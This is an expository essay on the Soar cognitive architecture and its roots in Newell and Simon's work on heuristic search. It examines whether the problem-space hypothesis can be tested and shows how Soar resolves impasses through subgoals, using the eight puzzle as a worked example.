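# Soar, the Problem-Space Hypothesis and the Fate of General Agents Built on Search

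## From the General Problem Solver to Soar

Soar is an artificial intelligence program that Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. They meant it to become generally intelligent, and they designed it to treat every task as a search through possible situations for one that meets the goal. When Soar lacks the knowledge to choose its next move, it works on that choice as a smaller problem and stores the answer as a rule so that it need not repeat the search. The idea of thinking as search was about 25 years old by then, and Newell had done much to develop it, mostly with the social scientist Herbert Simon.

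### Problems as search

The eight puzzle shows what search means here. Eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board with one empty square, and any tile next to the empty square can slide into it. Each arrangement of the tiles is a *state*. Each slide is an *operator*, an action that turns one state into another. A *goal test* checks whether a state is a desired one. In this puzzle, the test compares the board with a given arrangement, such as the tiles in numerical order. Chess needs a more general test because many different positions are checkmate. The states and operators together make up a *problem space*, and solving the puzzle means finding a sequence of slides from the starting board to the goal.

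Nine squares allow 9! = 362,880 arrangements, but legal slides connect only half of them to any given start. That leaves 181,440 reachable states, the figure in the lecture notes *Solving Problems by Searching*, and a computer can easily hold them all. The paths are a different matter. A typical solution takes about twenty slides, and a typical board offers about three, so a program that blindly tries every sequence of twenty slides has to deal with

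3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

paths. That is about 3.5 billion routes through a puzzle with fewer than 200,000 positions. The program can avoid most of this waste by remembering the boards it has already visited, but that remedy soon runs out, because the same puzzle on a four-by-four board has about ten trillion reachable states and on a five-by-five board roughly 10²⁵.

In general, *B* choices at each of *D* steps give *B* to the power *D* paths, so even a little guidance can greatly reduce the search. Cutting the choices worth trying from three a step to one and a half shrinks the twenty-step search from 3.5 billion paths to about 3,300. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb that makes such cuts, and *heuristic search* is search guided in this way. In the eight puzzle, one heuristic is to prefer slides that leave fewer tiles out of place. This rule can mislead, since a solution sometimes has to move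 a correctly placed tile out of the way for a while, but it is usually much better than no guidance.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

In November 1954 Newell, then at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, heard a talk on a pattern-recognition program and decided to devote himself to programs that think. He first designed a chess program, but computers then had too little memory for it. He, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw then chose logic as a simpler problem. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recall in *In Pursuit of Mind* that they chose it partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their program, the Logic Theorist, produced its first proof on 9 August 1956. Its states were logical expressions, and its operators made new expressions by combining, altering or taking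 apart existing ones.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) report in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that they gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and let it use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. They estimated that an exhaustive search would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. They had devised the exhaustive procedure themselves, so the comparison supports selective search over blind enumeration but does not show whether their heuristics were the best available.

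A smaller experiment in the same paper matters more for what came later. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When the experimenters erased those theorems, it found no proof. When they restored one useful theorem, it succeeded, but took fifteen minutes and three steps instead of one. Stored theorems replaced searches that would otherwise have taken longer or failed.

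Everything in the Logic Theorist was specific to logic. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon started on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which separated the machinery of problem solving from the description of the task. They based much of this machinery on how people solve problems. They had asked subjects to think aloud while working on logic problems, and the transcripts showed the subjects choosing actions by how much closer each would bring them to the goal. Newell and Simon called this *means-ends analysis*.

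Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate means-ends analysis with a journey from the computer science department in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The procedure first computes the differences between the current state and the goal and takes the most important one, a distance of more than 2,000 miles. It then selects an operator that reduces that kind of difference, a commercial flight, before checking whether the flight is possible. The traveller is not at an airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and getting a ticket become subproblems. The procedure handles each in the same way, finding the difference (now a few miles), choosing an operator (perhaps a cab), and checking whether that operator can apply.

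*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963), an internal manual, shows how general GPS was. It divides the program into a core, which dealt with "objects" and "operators" only in the abstract, and a separate "task environment" for each kind of problem. A programmer had to write that environment by hand: the routines that compared two expressions, the list of differences worth noticing, and the table linking each difference to operators that might reduce it. This version had two complete environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries-and-cannibals river-crossing puzzle. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment another 2,100. Using one core for two quite different tasks was new, but a person had already decided what a state should contain and which actions counted, and that is often the hard part. For instance,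 a puzzle where letters stand for digits gets easier once the states also record the carries between columns and whether a letter's value is odd or even, but GPS had no way to discover this.

### From human transcripts to rules

Newell and Simon kept collecting transcripts. In one, a subject was told that D is 5 and worked on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit. The subject concluded that T must be 0, since 5 and 5 make 10, then tried R = 7 and followed up what this implied for L and G. Newell and Simon charted such sessions move by move as paths through a problem space. In their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972), they used these sessions as evidence for a theory of human thinking as heuristic search.

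The same transcripts showed how GPS differed from people. In the letter puzzles, many of the subjects' choices depended on some feature of the current situation and had little to do with the remaining distance to the goal. People also switched back and forth between a rough plan and its details, while a later planning version of GPS solved the whole problem in outline before filling in any details. And a GPS subroutine could keep searching deeper along an unproductive line because it had no access to the larger context.

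Newell and Simon's remedy was to break knowledge into small pieces, each with its own conditions of use. A *production* is an if-then rule of this kind, such as "if both digits in a column are known, then add them." In a *production system*, the rules make up the long-term memory, and a separate working memory describes the current situation. The system repeatedly matches the rules against working memory. A rule whose conditions hold can fire and change working memory, which may allow a different rule to match. No rule calls another, so the programmer does not set the order of steps in advance, as one would in an ordinary program.

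Others used productions to build *expert systems*, programs that rely on a large stock of specialist knowledge about one narrow field. The ancestor of these systems was DENDRAL, a program for problems of inference in organic chemistry. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum brought productions to DENDRAL after hearing Newell lecture on them at Stanford in 1967. In *On Generality and Problem Solving*, Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1970) used the program to discuss how too much generality hurts performance and how expertise might be coupled to general problem-solving processes. At Carnegie Mellon, John McDermott wrote R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It was one of the first AI systems in daily commercial use, but its rules could not be applied to other fields such as chemistry.

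### Two hypotheses about intelligence

Newell and Simon tried to say what all such programs had in common in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defines a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns that can stand for things), joins them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a machine has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough system of this kind can be organised to show general intelligence. They took human action as the measure of "general".

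Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. They cited twenty years of working programs, the success of symbolic models in psychology, and the absence of any rival theory stated in comparable detail. The programs are weaker evidence than they may look. By their own account, few of them performed at a professional level, and those that had to see, hear or move were nowhere near human ability, so getting from there to general intelligence took a good deal of extrapolation. The absence of rivals would no longer support the claim once a comparably detailed theory appeared.

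Under the heuristic search hypothesis, symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one of them is a solution. Newell and Simon stressed the value of keeping this search small, and they used school algebra to illustrate it. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C. Each step removes one difference between the equation and the form "X = something". Formally this is a search, but there is only one choice at each step, so the tree never branches. Chess programs of the time examined as many as a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, apparently because a master can recognise about 50,000 patterns on the board and knows what each one suggests.

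Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. A system with enough knowledge goes straight to its goal, and it searches only when that knowledge runs out. For those cases the field had a few *weak methods*, general procedures such as means-ends analysis that need little knowledge of the task. These methods slow the exponential growth of the search but do not prevent it.

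### The start of Soar

Newell had also begun to ask which parts of a mind stay the same whatever it is working on, a question that no program built for a single task could answer. He called these parts a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed set of mechanisms that an agent uses to acquire, store and apply knowledge in pursuit of goals. He compared the architecture to a computer's hardware and knowledge to its software. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), he concentrated increasingly on the limitations that had kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

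Newell's first large attempt was a project, begun in 1975, to build very large production systems. Within a year the group had decided that a person should teach such a system by instruction and never write its rules one at a time. Laird, Rosenbloom and McDermott all worked on it. None of the resulting programs could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". It did produce good rule languages and, according to Laird and Rosenbloom, frustration with rules that lacked any higher-order organisation. The group came to think that problem spaces could supply that organisation.

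In 1981 Newell decided to write a tool for building problem spaces, for use in an introductory course and partly as an excuse to learn the programming language Lisp. He ran out of time and recruited Laird. The course never made serious use of the tool, but the two were also looking for one scheme that would cover all the weak methods. After other notations failed, they turned to a production language that Rosenbloom and Newell had developed for research on how people improve with practice. They named the new system SOR, for state, operator and result, which soon became Soar. It was running by mid-1982. The following summer Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom agreed to make it the centre of their research, as a candidate architecture for general intelligence.

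In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) wanted a system that could work on the full range of tasks, from highly routine ones to extremely difficult open-ended problems. It was to use every problem-solving method and representation those tasks might require, and to learn about all aspects of the tasks and its own performance on them. They intended to base all of this on the problem-space hypothesis, the claim that search in a problem space underlies all goal-directed thought, including routine behaviour.

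They acknowledged that Soar did this "only in part". The major pieces they listed as missing included deliberate planning, recovery from errors in learning, interaction with an outside environment, acquiring new tasks automatically, and creating new ways to represent those tasks. Programmers had done the last two by hand for GPS.

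## What the problem-space hypothesis claims

Newell first stated the problem-space hypothesis in his 1980 paper "Reasoning, Problem Solving and Decision Processes". He and Simon had already used problem spaces to explain how people work on puzzles. Newell now proposed that the problem space is the fundamental organisational unit of all goal-directed behaviour, from a familiar morning routine to a difficult logic proof. Newell and colleagues adopted the idea for Soar, and in 1987 they described the problem space as "the fundamental organization for all goal-oriented symbolic activity". The word "symbolic" narrows the claim slightly. It excludes behaviour such as blinking at a puff of air, which protects the eye but does not depend on a mental symbol for that goal.

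### Routine skill as search

AI researchers at the time commonly used problem spaces for hard problems and ordinary procedures for routine work. For instance, a program might search for a good sequence of moves but use fixed Lisp code to carry out each move. Soar's designers put the routine work into problem spaces too. Simple operators run directly as rules, but a complex one, such as factoring a polynomial within an algebra problem, gets its own problem space.

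This sounds odd, because someone following a routine does not seem to be searching for anything. The explanation lies in *search control*, the knowledge of which operator to prefer. When that knowledge picks out the correct operator at every step, search control is complete and there is nothing left to try. The blind twenty-step search of the eight puzzle, with its 3²⁰ paths, shows how a search shrinks to this point. Each step at which the player already knows the right slide divides that number by three, so a player who knows the right slide at *k* of the twenty steps has

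3²⁰⁻ᵏ

paths left. Knowing half the slides leaves 59,049 paths, and knowing all twenty leaves 3⁰, which is one. The player who knows every slide moves through the same boards as someone who found that solution by trial and error, but never considers an alternative. The bold part of the hypothesis is that this one-path case differs from puzzle solving only in how much the player knows.

Newell and colleagues ran Soar on a few essentially algorithmic tasks, such as searching for a root of a quadratic equation. The runs show that Soar can carry out routine procedures in a problem space, but not that such procedures require one, since a few lines of Lisp would also find the root.

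### Two readings

A search with only one candidate at each step is unusual, and the meaning of the hypothesis changes considerably with how literally one takes the word "search".

The *descriptive reading* makes the very permissive claim that an observer can describe any goal-directed behaviour as movement through a space of states. VanLehn (1988) remarks in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* that virtually any human activity can be viewed as solving a problem.

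On the *process reading*, the system actually generates candidate actions or states at the moment of decision and compares them. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes how people do this. They tentatively choose an action, imagine its outcome, evaluate that outcome, and back up to try something else if they don't like it. Ohlsson also distinguishes rules that pick an action before its outcome is known from rules that judge the outcome afterwards. With complete search control, the system needs only the rules that pick an action, so it never judges an imagined outcome or backs up.

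One can check directly whether a program searches at run time. Soar has to generate each state by applying an operator, apart from the current state and perhaps a few remembered ones, because it does not hold the whole problem space in memory. A run that generates many states off the path it finally takes therefore involves a lot of search. If a run generates no such states, the process reading is false of that run, even if a problem space describes it well.

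When someone makes coffee in their own kitchen, the states are arrangements of kettle, water, filter and grounds, and the operators are actions such as filling and pouring, so the descriptive reading fits easily. The process reading does not fit on an ordinary morning, because the person fills the kettle without weighing other ways to begin. But if there are no filters, the process reading is true for the half minute in which the person thinks of using kitchen paper, imagines it tearing, considers a trip to the shop and settles for tea.

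Adding 47 and 38 on paper is more rigid. The psychologist John Anderson (1982) drew column addition as a chart of goals, with productions leading from one to the next. A person starts with the rightmost column, adds each digit in it to a running total, carries if necessary, and moves left. The chart branches at the carry, but the total of 15 determines which branch to take, and nobody tries both. Again, only the descriptive reading fits, not the process reading. But Anderson's chart describes the same behaviour in terms of goals and rules, without mentioning search, so the descriptive reading's fit is weak evidence that problem spaces are fundamental.

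A chess master who replies instantly is choosing one operator from perhaps thirty legal moves. If the master recognises the position and knows what to play, the master doesn't compare moves, even though chess is the standard example of a search problem. Later in the game, the same master may spend ten minutes imagining replies and comparing the resulting positions. The instant move could instead have come from a very fast unconscious search. Response times offer a way to test this, because comparing candidates takes time and a player who is doing it should take longer when a position offers more plausible moves.

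The nine-dot puzzle is a harder case for both readings. The task is to join nine dots arranged in a square by drawing four straight lines without lifting the pencil. Most people assume that the lines must stay inside the square, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. Burns and Vollmeyer (2000), in *Problem Solving*, discuss an experiment in which Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba found that people had to drop this assumption to solve the puzzle, but that dropping it did not guarantee success. People stuck on the puzzle do generate and compare candidates, as the process reading requires, but they do so in a space that leaves out the answer. An observer who knows the solution can always define a larger space that includes it, but while this describes the solved problem well enough, it doesn't explain how anyone came to use the larger space.

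Soar's designers took a position between the two readings. Their program holds a current state and selects an operator at every step, even in a routine, so its problem spaces are more than an observer's description. But it compares candidates only when its knowledge doesn't settle the choice. Selecting each step separately is more work than running a fixed procedure and has no benefit on an ordinary morning, but on the morning without filters it lets the system start deliberating at exactly the step that went wrong.

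### Stored knowledge and deliberation

If routine and search lie on one scale, a designer can choose where on it to put a system. Newell discussed this choice in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), based on his 1987 William James Lectures at Harvard. He distinguished *problem search*, which moves through a problem space and creates new states, from *knowledge search*, which looks through the system's own memory for anything relevant to the current choice. A designer can organise the memory for fast retrieval because it already exists, but can't do the same for states the system has not yet generated.

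A system can therefore do well by preparation, which means storing a lot of knowledge for immediate use, or by deliberation, which means examining many situations before acting. Newell drew this as a graph, with stored knowledge on one axis and situations examined per task on the other. Curves on the graph join the combinations that perform equally well. Chess machines such as Hitech lie far towards deliberation, since they have modest chess knowledge but examine millions of positions for each move. Expert systems lie towards preparation. R1, which configured computer orders, had about 3,300 rules and did little search. Human chess masters are also well prepared. They know tens of thousands of patterns and examine perhaps a hundred positions, and in 1990 the best of them still beat the machines.

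The eight puzzle shows why a system usually needs both preparation and deliberation. Complete preparation would mean storing the best slide for every reachable board. For a given goal, that takes 181,440 entries, which a computer can easily store. The four-by-four version needs about ten trillion, and a table for chess would be far too large to store. Deliberation alone also scales badly, because the number of paths multiplies with every extra step. The best mixture depends on the cost of memory and computing speed, so it can shift as hardware changes.

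Preparation can also speed up deliberation without replacing any of it. Newell had noticed in the 1950s that only between 4,000 and 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in chess, but that was too many to work out in advance on the computers of the time. Twenty years later, as Laird and Rosenbloom recount, a chance conversation about the figure led to Hitech's move generator, which stored all of these moves in hardware and tested them against the current position in parallel.

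Two systems on the same curve may still respond very differently to something new. Stored knowledge helps with cases that the builders foresaw or the system has met before. Deliberation can handle an unfamiliar case if the problem space contains a solution and the system has time to find it. The graph leaves out this difference because it compares performance on a single task, but the difference matters a great deal for a system meant to be general.

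### Whether evidence could count against it

Burns and Vollmeyer object that problem-space search is a useful language but "makes no testable predictions, so there can be no competing theory". They point out that introductory psychology textbooks describe rival theories of perception, attention and memory, with the evidence for each, but their chapters on problem solving all cover much the same list of phenomena and present no competing theories.

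This objection succeeds against the descriptive reading, because if any goal-directed behaviour counts as a path through some space, no behaviour could show that the hypothesis is false. The process reading could be shown false, because a person may not compare alternatives on a given occasion. Newell and Simon tested such claims. Ohlsson explains that they charted a subject's path from the transcript, worked out rules that would produce the same choices, and ran the rules as a program. If the program failed to run, or behaved unlike the subject, the explanation was wrong.

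A failure of this kind counts against one proposed space and one set of rules. The researcher can propose another space and keep the general hypothesis. Soar also fixes how decisions and learning work, but a Soar model of a particular task still needs further assumptions. A Soar model of how people reason through syllogisms had nine main assumptions, only five of which belonged to the architecture. Its account of where people's errors come from was one of the assumptions made specifically for reasoning tasks, so a good match with human errors would tell us little about problem spaces. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) raises a related difficulty, which it calls irrelevant specification. To get a program to run, researchers must settle details that the theory leaves open, and the program's success or failure may depend on them. The article concludes that Newell's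 arguments for unified theories do not adequately answer this problem.

Newell's defence was that a theory this broad should be corrected and extended over many years, not dropped after one failed prediction. This is reasonable for a research programme, but it means the hypothesis is worth keeping only if it leads to more specific theories that can be proved wrong.

Burns and Vollmeyer try to supply one by building on a 1974 proposal by Simon and Glenn Lea that people search two spaces at once. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A player looking for a sequence of moves that does this searches an *instance space*, whose states are arrangements of the disks. A player looking for a rule that works for any stack also searches a *rule space*, whose states are possible rules. One such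 rule might make the first move depend on whether the number of disks is odd or even.

Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak tested this distinction in 1996 with a task in which people changed a system's inputs and watched its outputs without knowing the equations that connected them. One group knew from the start which outputs they would have to produce, and the other learned this only after exploring. The group with the early target learned less about the system and did worse when the experimenters set a new target. The strategies people used suggested that this group had been looking for a path to the goal, while the other had been testing rules. The result supports a theory that specifies which spaces people search and when, but it gives little support to the general hypothesis, which would have been just as compatible with the opposite result.

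The problem-space hypothesis can cover all goal-directed behaviour, or it can make a testable claim about what happens just before a decision, but it is hard to see how it could do both. The process reading is false as a claim about every decision, because it doesn't describe how people make an ordinary cup of coffee.

### General strategies and human error

Ohlsson trained in these methods at Carnegie Mellon and still regards heuristic search as the core of our understanding of how people solve unfamiliar problems. But he thinks Newell and Simon failed to find the general problem-solving strategies they were looking for, and that their method lacked a systematic way to combine results from different people. After the early 1990s, questions about problem solving no longer drove research on complex thought.

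The hypothesis can survive that failure because it requires only that people's strategies all operate on states and operators, not that people share a strategy. Laird and Newell designed Soar along these lines. They wanted its knowledge of the task to produce the appropriate behaviour, so that it never had to select a method by name. For example, if the program has knowledge of which of two states is better and uses it to choose each step, the result is hill climbing. By 1987 Newell and colleagues had obtained more than a dozen weak methods this way, including means-ends analysis and several standard procedures for games.

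A problem may allow several problem spaces, and a space may allow several strategies, each with its own path. A psychologist who knows only that a person is searching a problem space can therefore predict very little about what that person will do next. The prediction has to be based on the person's knowledge, which varies between people and takes a lot of work to uncover.

Another objection is that problem spaces describe competence but not performance. In linguistics, competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is what they actually say, including slips. A problem space for addition similarly lays out the correct steps but doesn't explain why people forget to carry or slow down when they are tired.

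*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes an ideal agent that always selects an action it knows will lead to one of its goals, with no limit on how much knowledge it can use at once. A real system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates this ideal. *Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) attributes the gap between real systems and the ideal to the architecture. It lists memory errors, slips of the tongue and failures of rational choice among the places where the architecture "shows through".

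Anyone who knows the rules of the eight puzzle has, in a sense, all the information needed to pick the best slide, since the rules and the current board together determine it. An ideal agent would see the best slide immediately. A person or a computer has to work it out, and search is a way of doing that with limited resources. This answer to the objection is incomplete, though. It explains why real systems search at all, but explaining any particular mistake requires details of the architecture that the problem-space hypothesis doesn't supply.

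### Where problem spaces come from

Newell and Simon suggested in the early 1970s that the field should ask where problem spaces and search strategies come from. The question matters because the way people understand a problem can decide whether they solve it. In 1977 John Hayes and Simon gave people several versions of the Tower of Hanoi that had different descriptions but the same underlying structure. Some versions were much easier than others, which the structure alone could not explain.

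One reply is that people also search for a representation. In a 1983 study, Jill Larkin gave five expert physicists a difficult problem. Two chose the right type of analysis immediately, and the other three tried two or more before finding it. Trying one framing after another looks a lot like search, and it fits the process reading better than most routine behaviour does. Burns and Vollmeyer therefore add a third space, the *model space*, whose states are different understandings of how a task works. An analogy can act as an operator in this space, as when someone starts to think of electricity as flowing water.

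They admit that psychologists understand this space least. It has no goal test in the usual sense, because a better understanding may always be possible, and a person can judge only whether the current one seems to work. There is also a risk of regress, because a search through possible representations needs its own states and operators, and something has to supply those. A person's experience might supply them, but then much of the explanation lies in that experience.

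Soar can carry out such a search. As Rosenbloom and colleagues explain, its decision procedure selects problem spaces in the same way that it selects states and operators, and if it cannot choose between two spaces, it can treat that choice as a problem to solve. But it can choose only among spaces that its rules have proposed. Programmers wrote those rules by hand in the early systems, though researchers have since had language models write problem spaces. On the nine-dot puzzle, Soar could compare a space that keeps the lines inside the square with one that lets them extend past it, but only if a rule had already proposed the larger space.

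## How Soar turns not knowing what to do into a subgoal

When the knowledge in Soar's productions is not enough for its fixed decision procedure to make a choice, Soar treats making that choice as a new problem with its own search. In 1987, Newell and colleagues explained this process using the eight puzzle, which is small enough to follow one decision at a time.

### Working memory and the context stack

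Soar organizes its working memory around a *context stack*. Each context has four slots, for a goal, a problem space, a state and an operator. A slot contains either a single object or the symbol "undecided". The top context belongs to the task, and every context below it belongs to a subgoal of the context above.

The objects in the slots are sets of labelled links. An eight-puzzle state has nine links called bindings, each joining one tile (or the blank) to one cell of the board. The tiles and cells never change, so Soar can represent a slide by swapping two bindings and copying the other seven.

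Working memory also contains *preferences*, statements about the candidates for a slot. One preference might be that sliding the 6 is better than sliding the 7 on a certain board. Productions can add objects and preferences to working memory, but they can't delete anything. A separate memory manager removes anything no longer connected to the stack. Only the decision procedure can change what is in the slots, so productions can't select an operator themselves.

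### The decision cycle

Soar runs in repeated *decision cycles*, each with two parts. In the *elaboration phase*, every production whose conditions hold fires in parallel, though the computers of the time had to simulate this. What these productions add to working memory may cause more productions to match, leading to further rounds. The phase ends when no production has anything left to add, usually in fewer than ten rounds. If it runs too long, Soar cuts it off after a preset number of rounds, typically 100. On one computer in the 1980s, a whole cycle took about a second and involved about eight production firings.

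Most other production systems picked one matching rule at each step and fired it, so the method for picking rules controlled the program's behaviour. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) compares Soar's productions to a memory. The conditions of a production specify when a piece of knowledge is relevant, and firing the production retrieves it. Retrieving too much does little harm, because Soar does not act until its decision procedure has processed all of it.

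The decision procedure works down the context stack from the top, checking the problem space, then the state, then the operator in each context. It stops at the first slot where the preferences call for a change, makes that change, resets the slots below it to "undecided", and removes any lower contexts. A new cycle then begins. Changes near the top come first because everything below depends on them. For example, a half-finished comparison of two slides is useless once the board has changed.

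For each slot, the procedure has seven kinds of preference to work with. *Acceptable* makes an object a candidate and *reject* rules it out. *Better*, *worse* and *indifferent* compare it with another candidate, while *best* and *worst* place it at the top or bottom of the order. (An indifferent preference can also stand alone, without naming a second candidate.) The procedure first keeps every object that is acceptable and not rejected. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, where

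*x* dominates *y* if *x* is better than *y* and *y* is not also better than *x*.

If one candidate remains, it fills the slot. If several remain and the preferences mark them all as mutually indifferent, the procedure keeps the current object if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. If none remain, the slot keeps its current object unless a preference rejects that object.

The definition of dominance needs its second half because productions may create contradictory preferences. If one creates a preference for *x* over *y* and another creates the reverse, neither candidate dominates and both survive. The procedure also doesn't count preferences, so a single rejection eliminates a candidate however many productions mark it acceptable. No preference can express how much better one candidate is than another.

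When Soar has no preference between two candidates, the decision fails unless Soar has knowledge that the choice doesn't matter, in which case it picks at random. It does not take the lack of a preference to mean that the candidates are equally good.

### Four kinds of impasse

A failed decision is an *impasse*. The 1987 version of Soar distinguishes four kinds.

A *tie* occurs when several candidates remain and Soar's preferences neither distinguish between them nor mark them as indifferent. In the eight puzzle, this happens whenever two or more slides are possible and no production favours any of them.

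A *no-change* impasse occurs when the procedure reaches the bottom of the stack without changing the value of any slot. Usually Soar has selected an operator that its productions can't carry out. Rosenbloom and colleagues describe a program that learned subtraction. To work out 22 − 3, Soar selects the operator that writes the difference in the right-hand column, but this operator can't apply while the lower digit, 3, is larger than the upper, 2. The subgoal ends when borrowing has turned the 2 into 12. Other operators are too big for one step. A Soar program that configured computers had 34 operators, and its productions carried out 26 of them directly. The other eight, such as configuring a cabinet, needed their own problem spaces.

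In a *rejection* impasse, a preference rejects the current choice and no candidates remain to replace it. Suppose a puzzle board allows three slides, and Soar has already tried and rejected two. If it selects the third and then rejects that too, it has no slides left to try on this board.

The remaining kind of impasse is a *conflict*, in which contradictory preferences rank each surviving candidate as better than the other. Newell and colleagues had seen few conflicts in practice and had little confidence in how Soar handled them.

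Soar responds to all four kinds of impasse by adding a new context to the bottom of the stack. The new goal is to resolve the impasse, and the architecture attaches a description of the impasse to it, giving its kind, the slot where it arose and the objects involved. The other three slots start as "undecided". The decision cycle then continues with one more context to fill, and it can reach another impasse there. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) lists three kinds of impasse in the current version of Soar and calls the new context a "substate".

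### A tie in the eight puzzle

The example begins with the board on the left and aims for the board on the right. A dot marks the blank.

```
  start        after one slide        goal

  2 8 3            2 8 3             1 2 3
  1 6 4            1 . 4             8 . 4
  7 . 5            7 6 5             7 6 5
```

Seven productions define the task. One proposes the eight-puzzle problem space, two set up the starting board and the goal board, and one checks whether the current board matches the goal. Another proposes a slide for each tile next to the blank. The last two carry out a slide: one swaps the bindings of the moving tile and the blank, and the other copies the remaining bindings to the new state. Soar can search for a solution with these seven and its general default productions, though without much direction.

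Newell and colleagues add two productions to guide the choice of slide. One gives a worst preference to the slide that would undo the previous slide. The other gives a best preference to any slide that moves a tile into its goal position.

With all nine in place, Soar selects the problem space in the first cycle and the starting board in the second. In the third, it can slide the 6, the 7 or the 5, which are all next to the blank. The 6 belongs at the bottom centre, so sliding it down gets a best preference and Soar selects that move. The fourth cycle produces the middle board in the diagram. Now four tiles are next to the blank. Sliding the 6 back up gets a worst preference, but no preference ranks the 8, the 1 or the 4 above the others, because none of them belongs in the centre, so the fifth cycle ends in a tie.

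To show how Soar resolves a tie, Newell and colleagues go back to the starting board and remove the production that favours moving a tile into its goal position. Sliding the 6, the 7 and the 5 now tie immediately. Soar creates a subgoal to choose between them, and general productions propose a *selection space* for it. The states in this space hold evaluations of the tied slides, and its only operator evaluates one slide. Choosing which slide to evaluate first could cause another tie, so the general productions make the three evaluations indifferent, which lets Soar start with any of them.

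Suppose Soar starts with the 6. It selects the evaluation operator but can't carry it out, because it has no production that can evaluate a slide directly. This no-change impasse creates a third context, in which Soar reconstructs the puzzle's problem space and starting board, makes the slide on an imagined board, and scores the result. A task-specific production gives a slide +1 if the tile moves into its goal position, −1 if it moves out of it, and 0 if it is out of position both before and after. The 6 scores +1. Soar evaluates the other two tiles the same way, and both score −1 because they start in their goal positions.

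Further productions turn the scores into preferences, which rank sliding the 6 above both alternatives and mark the alternatives as indifferent. These preferences break the tie in the top context, so the subgoal ends and Soar slides the 6 down again, this time as a real step in the task.

Soar can stop the comparison as soon as a preference settles the original choice, because the decision procedure starts from the top of the stack in every cycle. If only two slides tie and Soar rejects one after trying it, Soar selects the other without trying it.

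On the next board, sliding the 4 would move it out of position and score −1, while sliding the 8 or the 1 would score 0. Soar makes these two indifferent and chooses at random. Working through the scores by hand shows that if Soar slides the 8, the remaining scores lead straight to the goal, for a total of five slides. If it slides the 1, four more slides scoring 0 follow before the score improves again, and the total is nine. The scoring rule can't distinguish the two routes at this point because it looks only one slide ahead. Newell and colleagues report that Soar examined 20 states before solving the puzzle from a different starting board. They had switched off chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, for that run, so Soar kept none of its results for later.

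### Hill climbing without a hill-climbing program

In *steepest-ascent hill climbing*, a program scores every state it can reach in one step, moves to the best one, and repeats. Soar's slides follow this pattern exactly, although none of its productions describes hill climbing. Soar tries each slide in a separate subgoal just to score it, so the pattern is visible only across the slides as a whole.

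Newell and colleagues call the general claim the *weak-method emergence hypothesis*. It holds that the weak methods arise directly from a system acting on its knowledge of the task, so different knowledge should produce a different method. If Soar can recognise the goal board but can't score any other board, imagining one slide gives it nothing to compare. The result is a depth-first search, in which Soar has to continue from each imagined board, meeting another tie and imagining another slide until it reaches the goal or a dead end.

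In a two-player game, Soar can also use the knowledge that an opponent makes every other move. It chooses the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest reply, which is the *minimax* method. Adding a rule that limits how far ahead Soar looks produces depth-bounded minimax. Adding another rule that drops lines of play that can't beat one already examined produces alpha-beta search, a standard method in chess programs. Each piece of knowledge has its own productions, and Soar still behaves sensibly, though differently, if a programmer leaves some of them out. Rosenbloom and colleagues call these pieces *method increments*. By 1991, versions of Soar had performed over 30 search methods, including mixtures of hill climbing and depth-first search that nobody had defined as a method.

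Newell and colleagues also explain why this works for weak methods in particular. A programmer who writes a procedure has to collect the relevant knowledge in advance and put it in an order that produces the right behaviour. But the standard weak methods are all forms of heuristic search, so Soar's problem spaces already supply the states, the operators and the need to choose. Only a link between a fact about the task and a preference is missing, and a single production can often provide it. The argument doesn't extend to methods that depend on a long, ordered sequence of actions. For those, Soar's designers let programmers name a method and write productions that respond to the name.

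The word "emergence" makes the demonstrations sound more surprising than they are. Although nobody programmed hill climbing, the researchers did program lookahead, using general productions that open the selection space, reconstruct the board and try each candidate. By 1991 this took 33 productions. The researchers also knew which extra facts would produce which methods. They showed that a programmer can change Soar's method by adding a fact, without rewriting a procedure or telling Soar when to use it. This is valuable in a system meant for many tasks, but the demonstrations don't show how Soar would acquire the facts itself.

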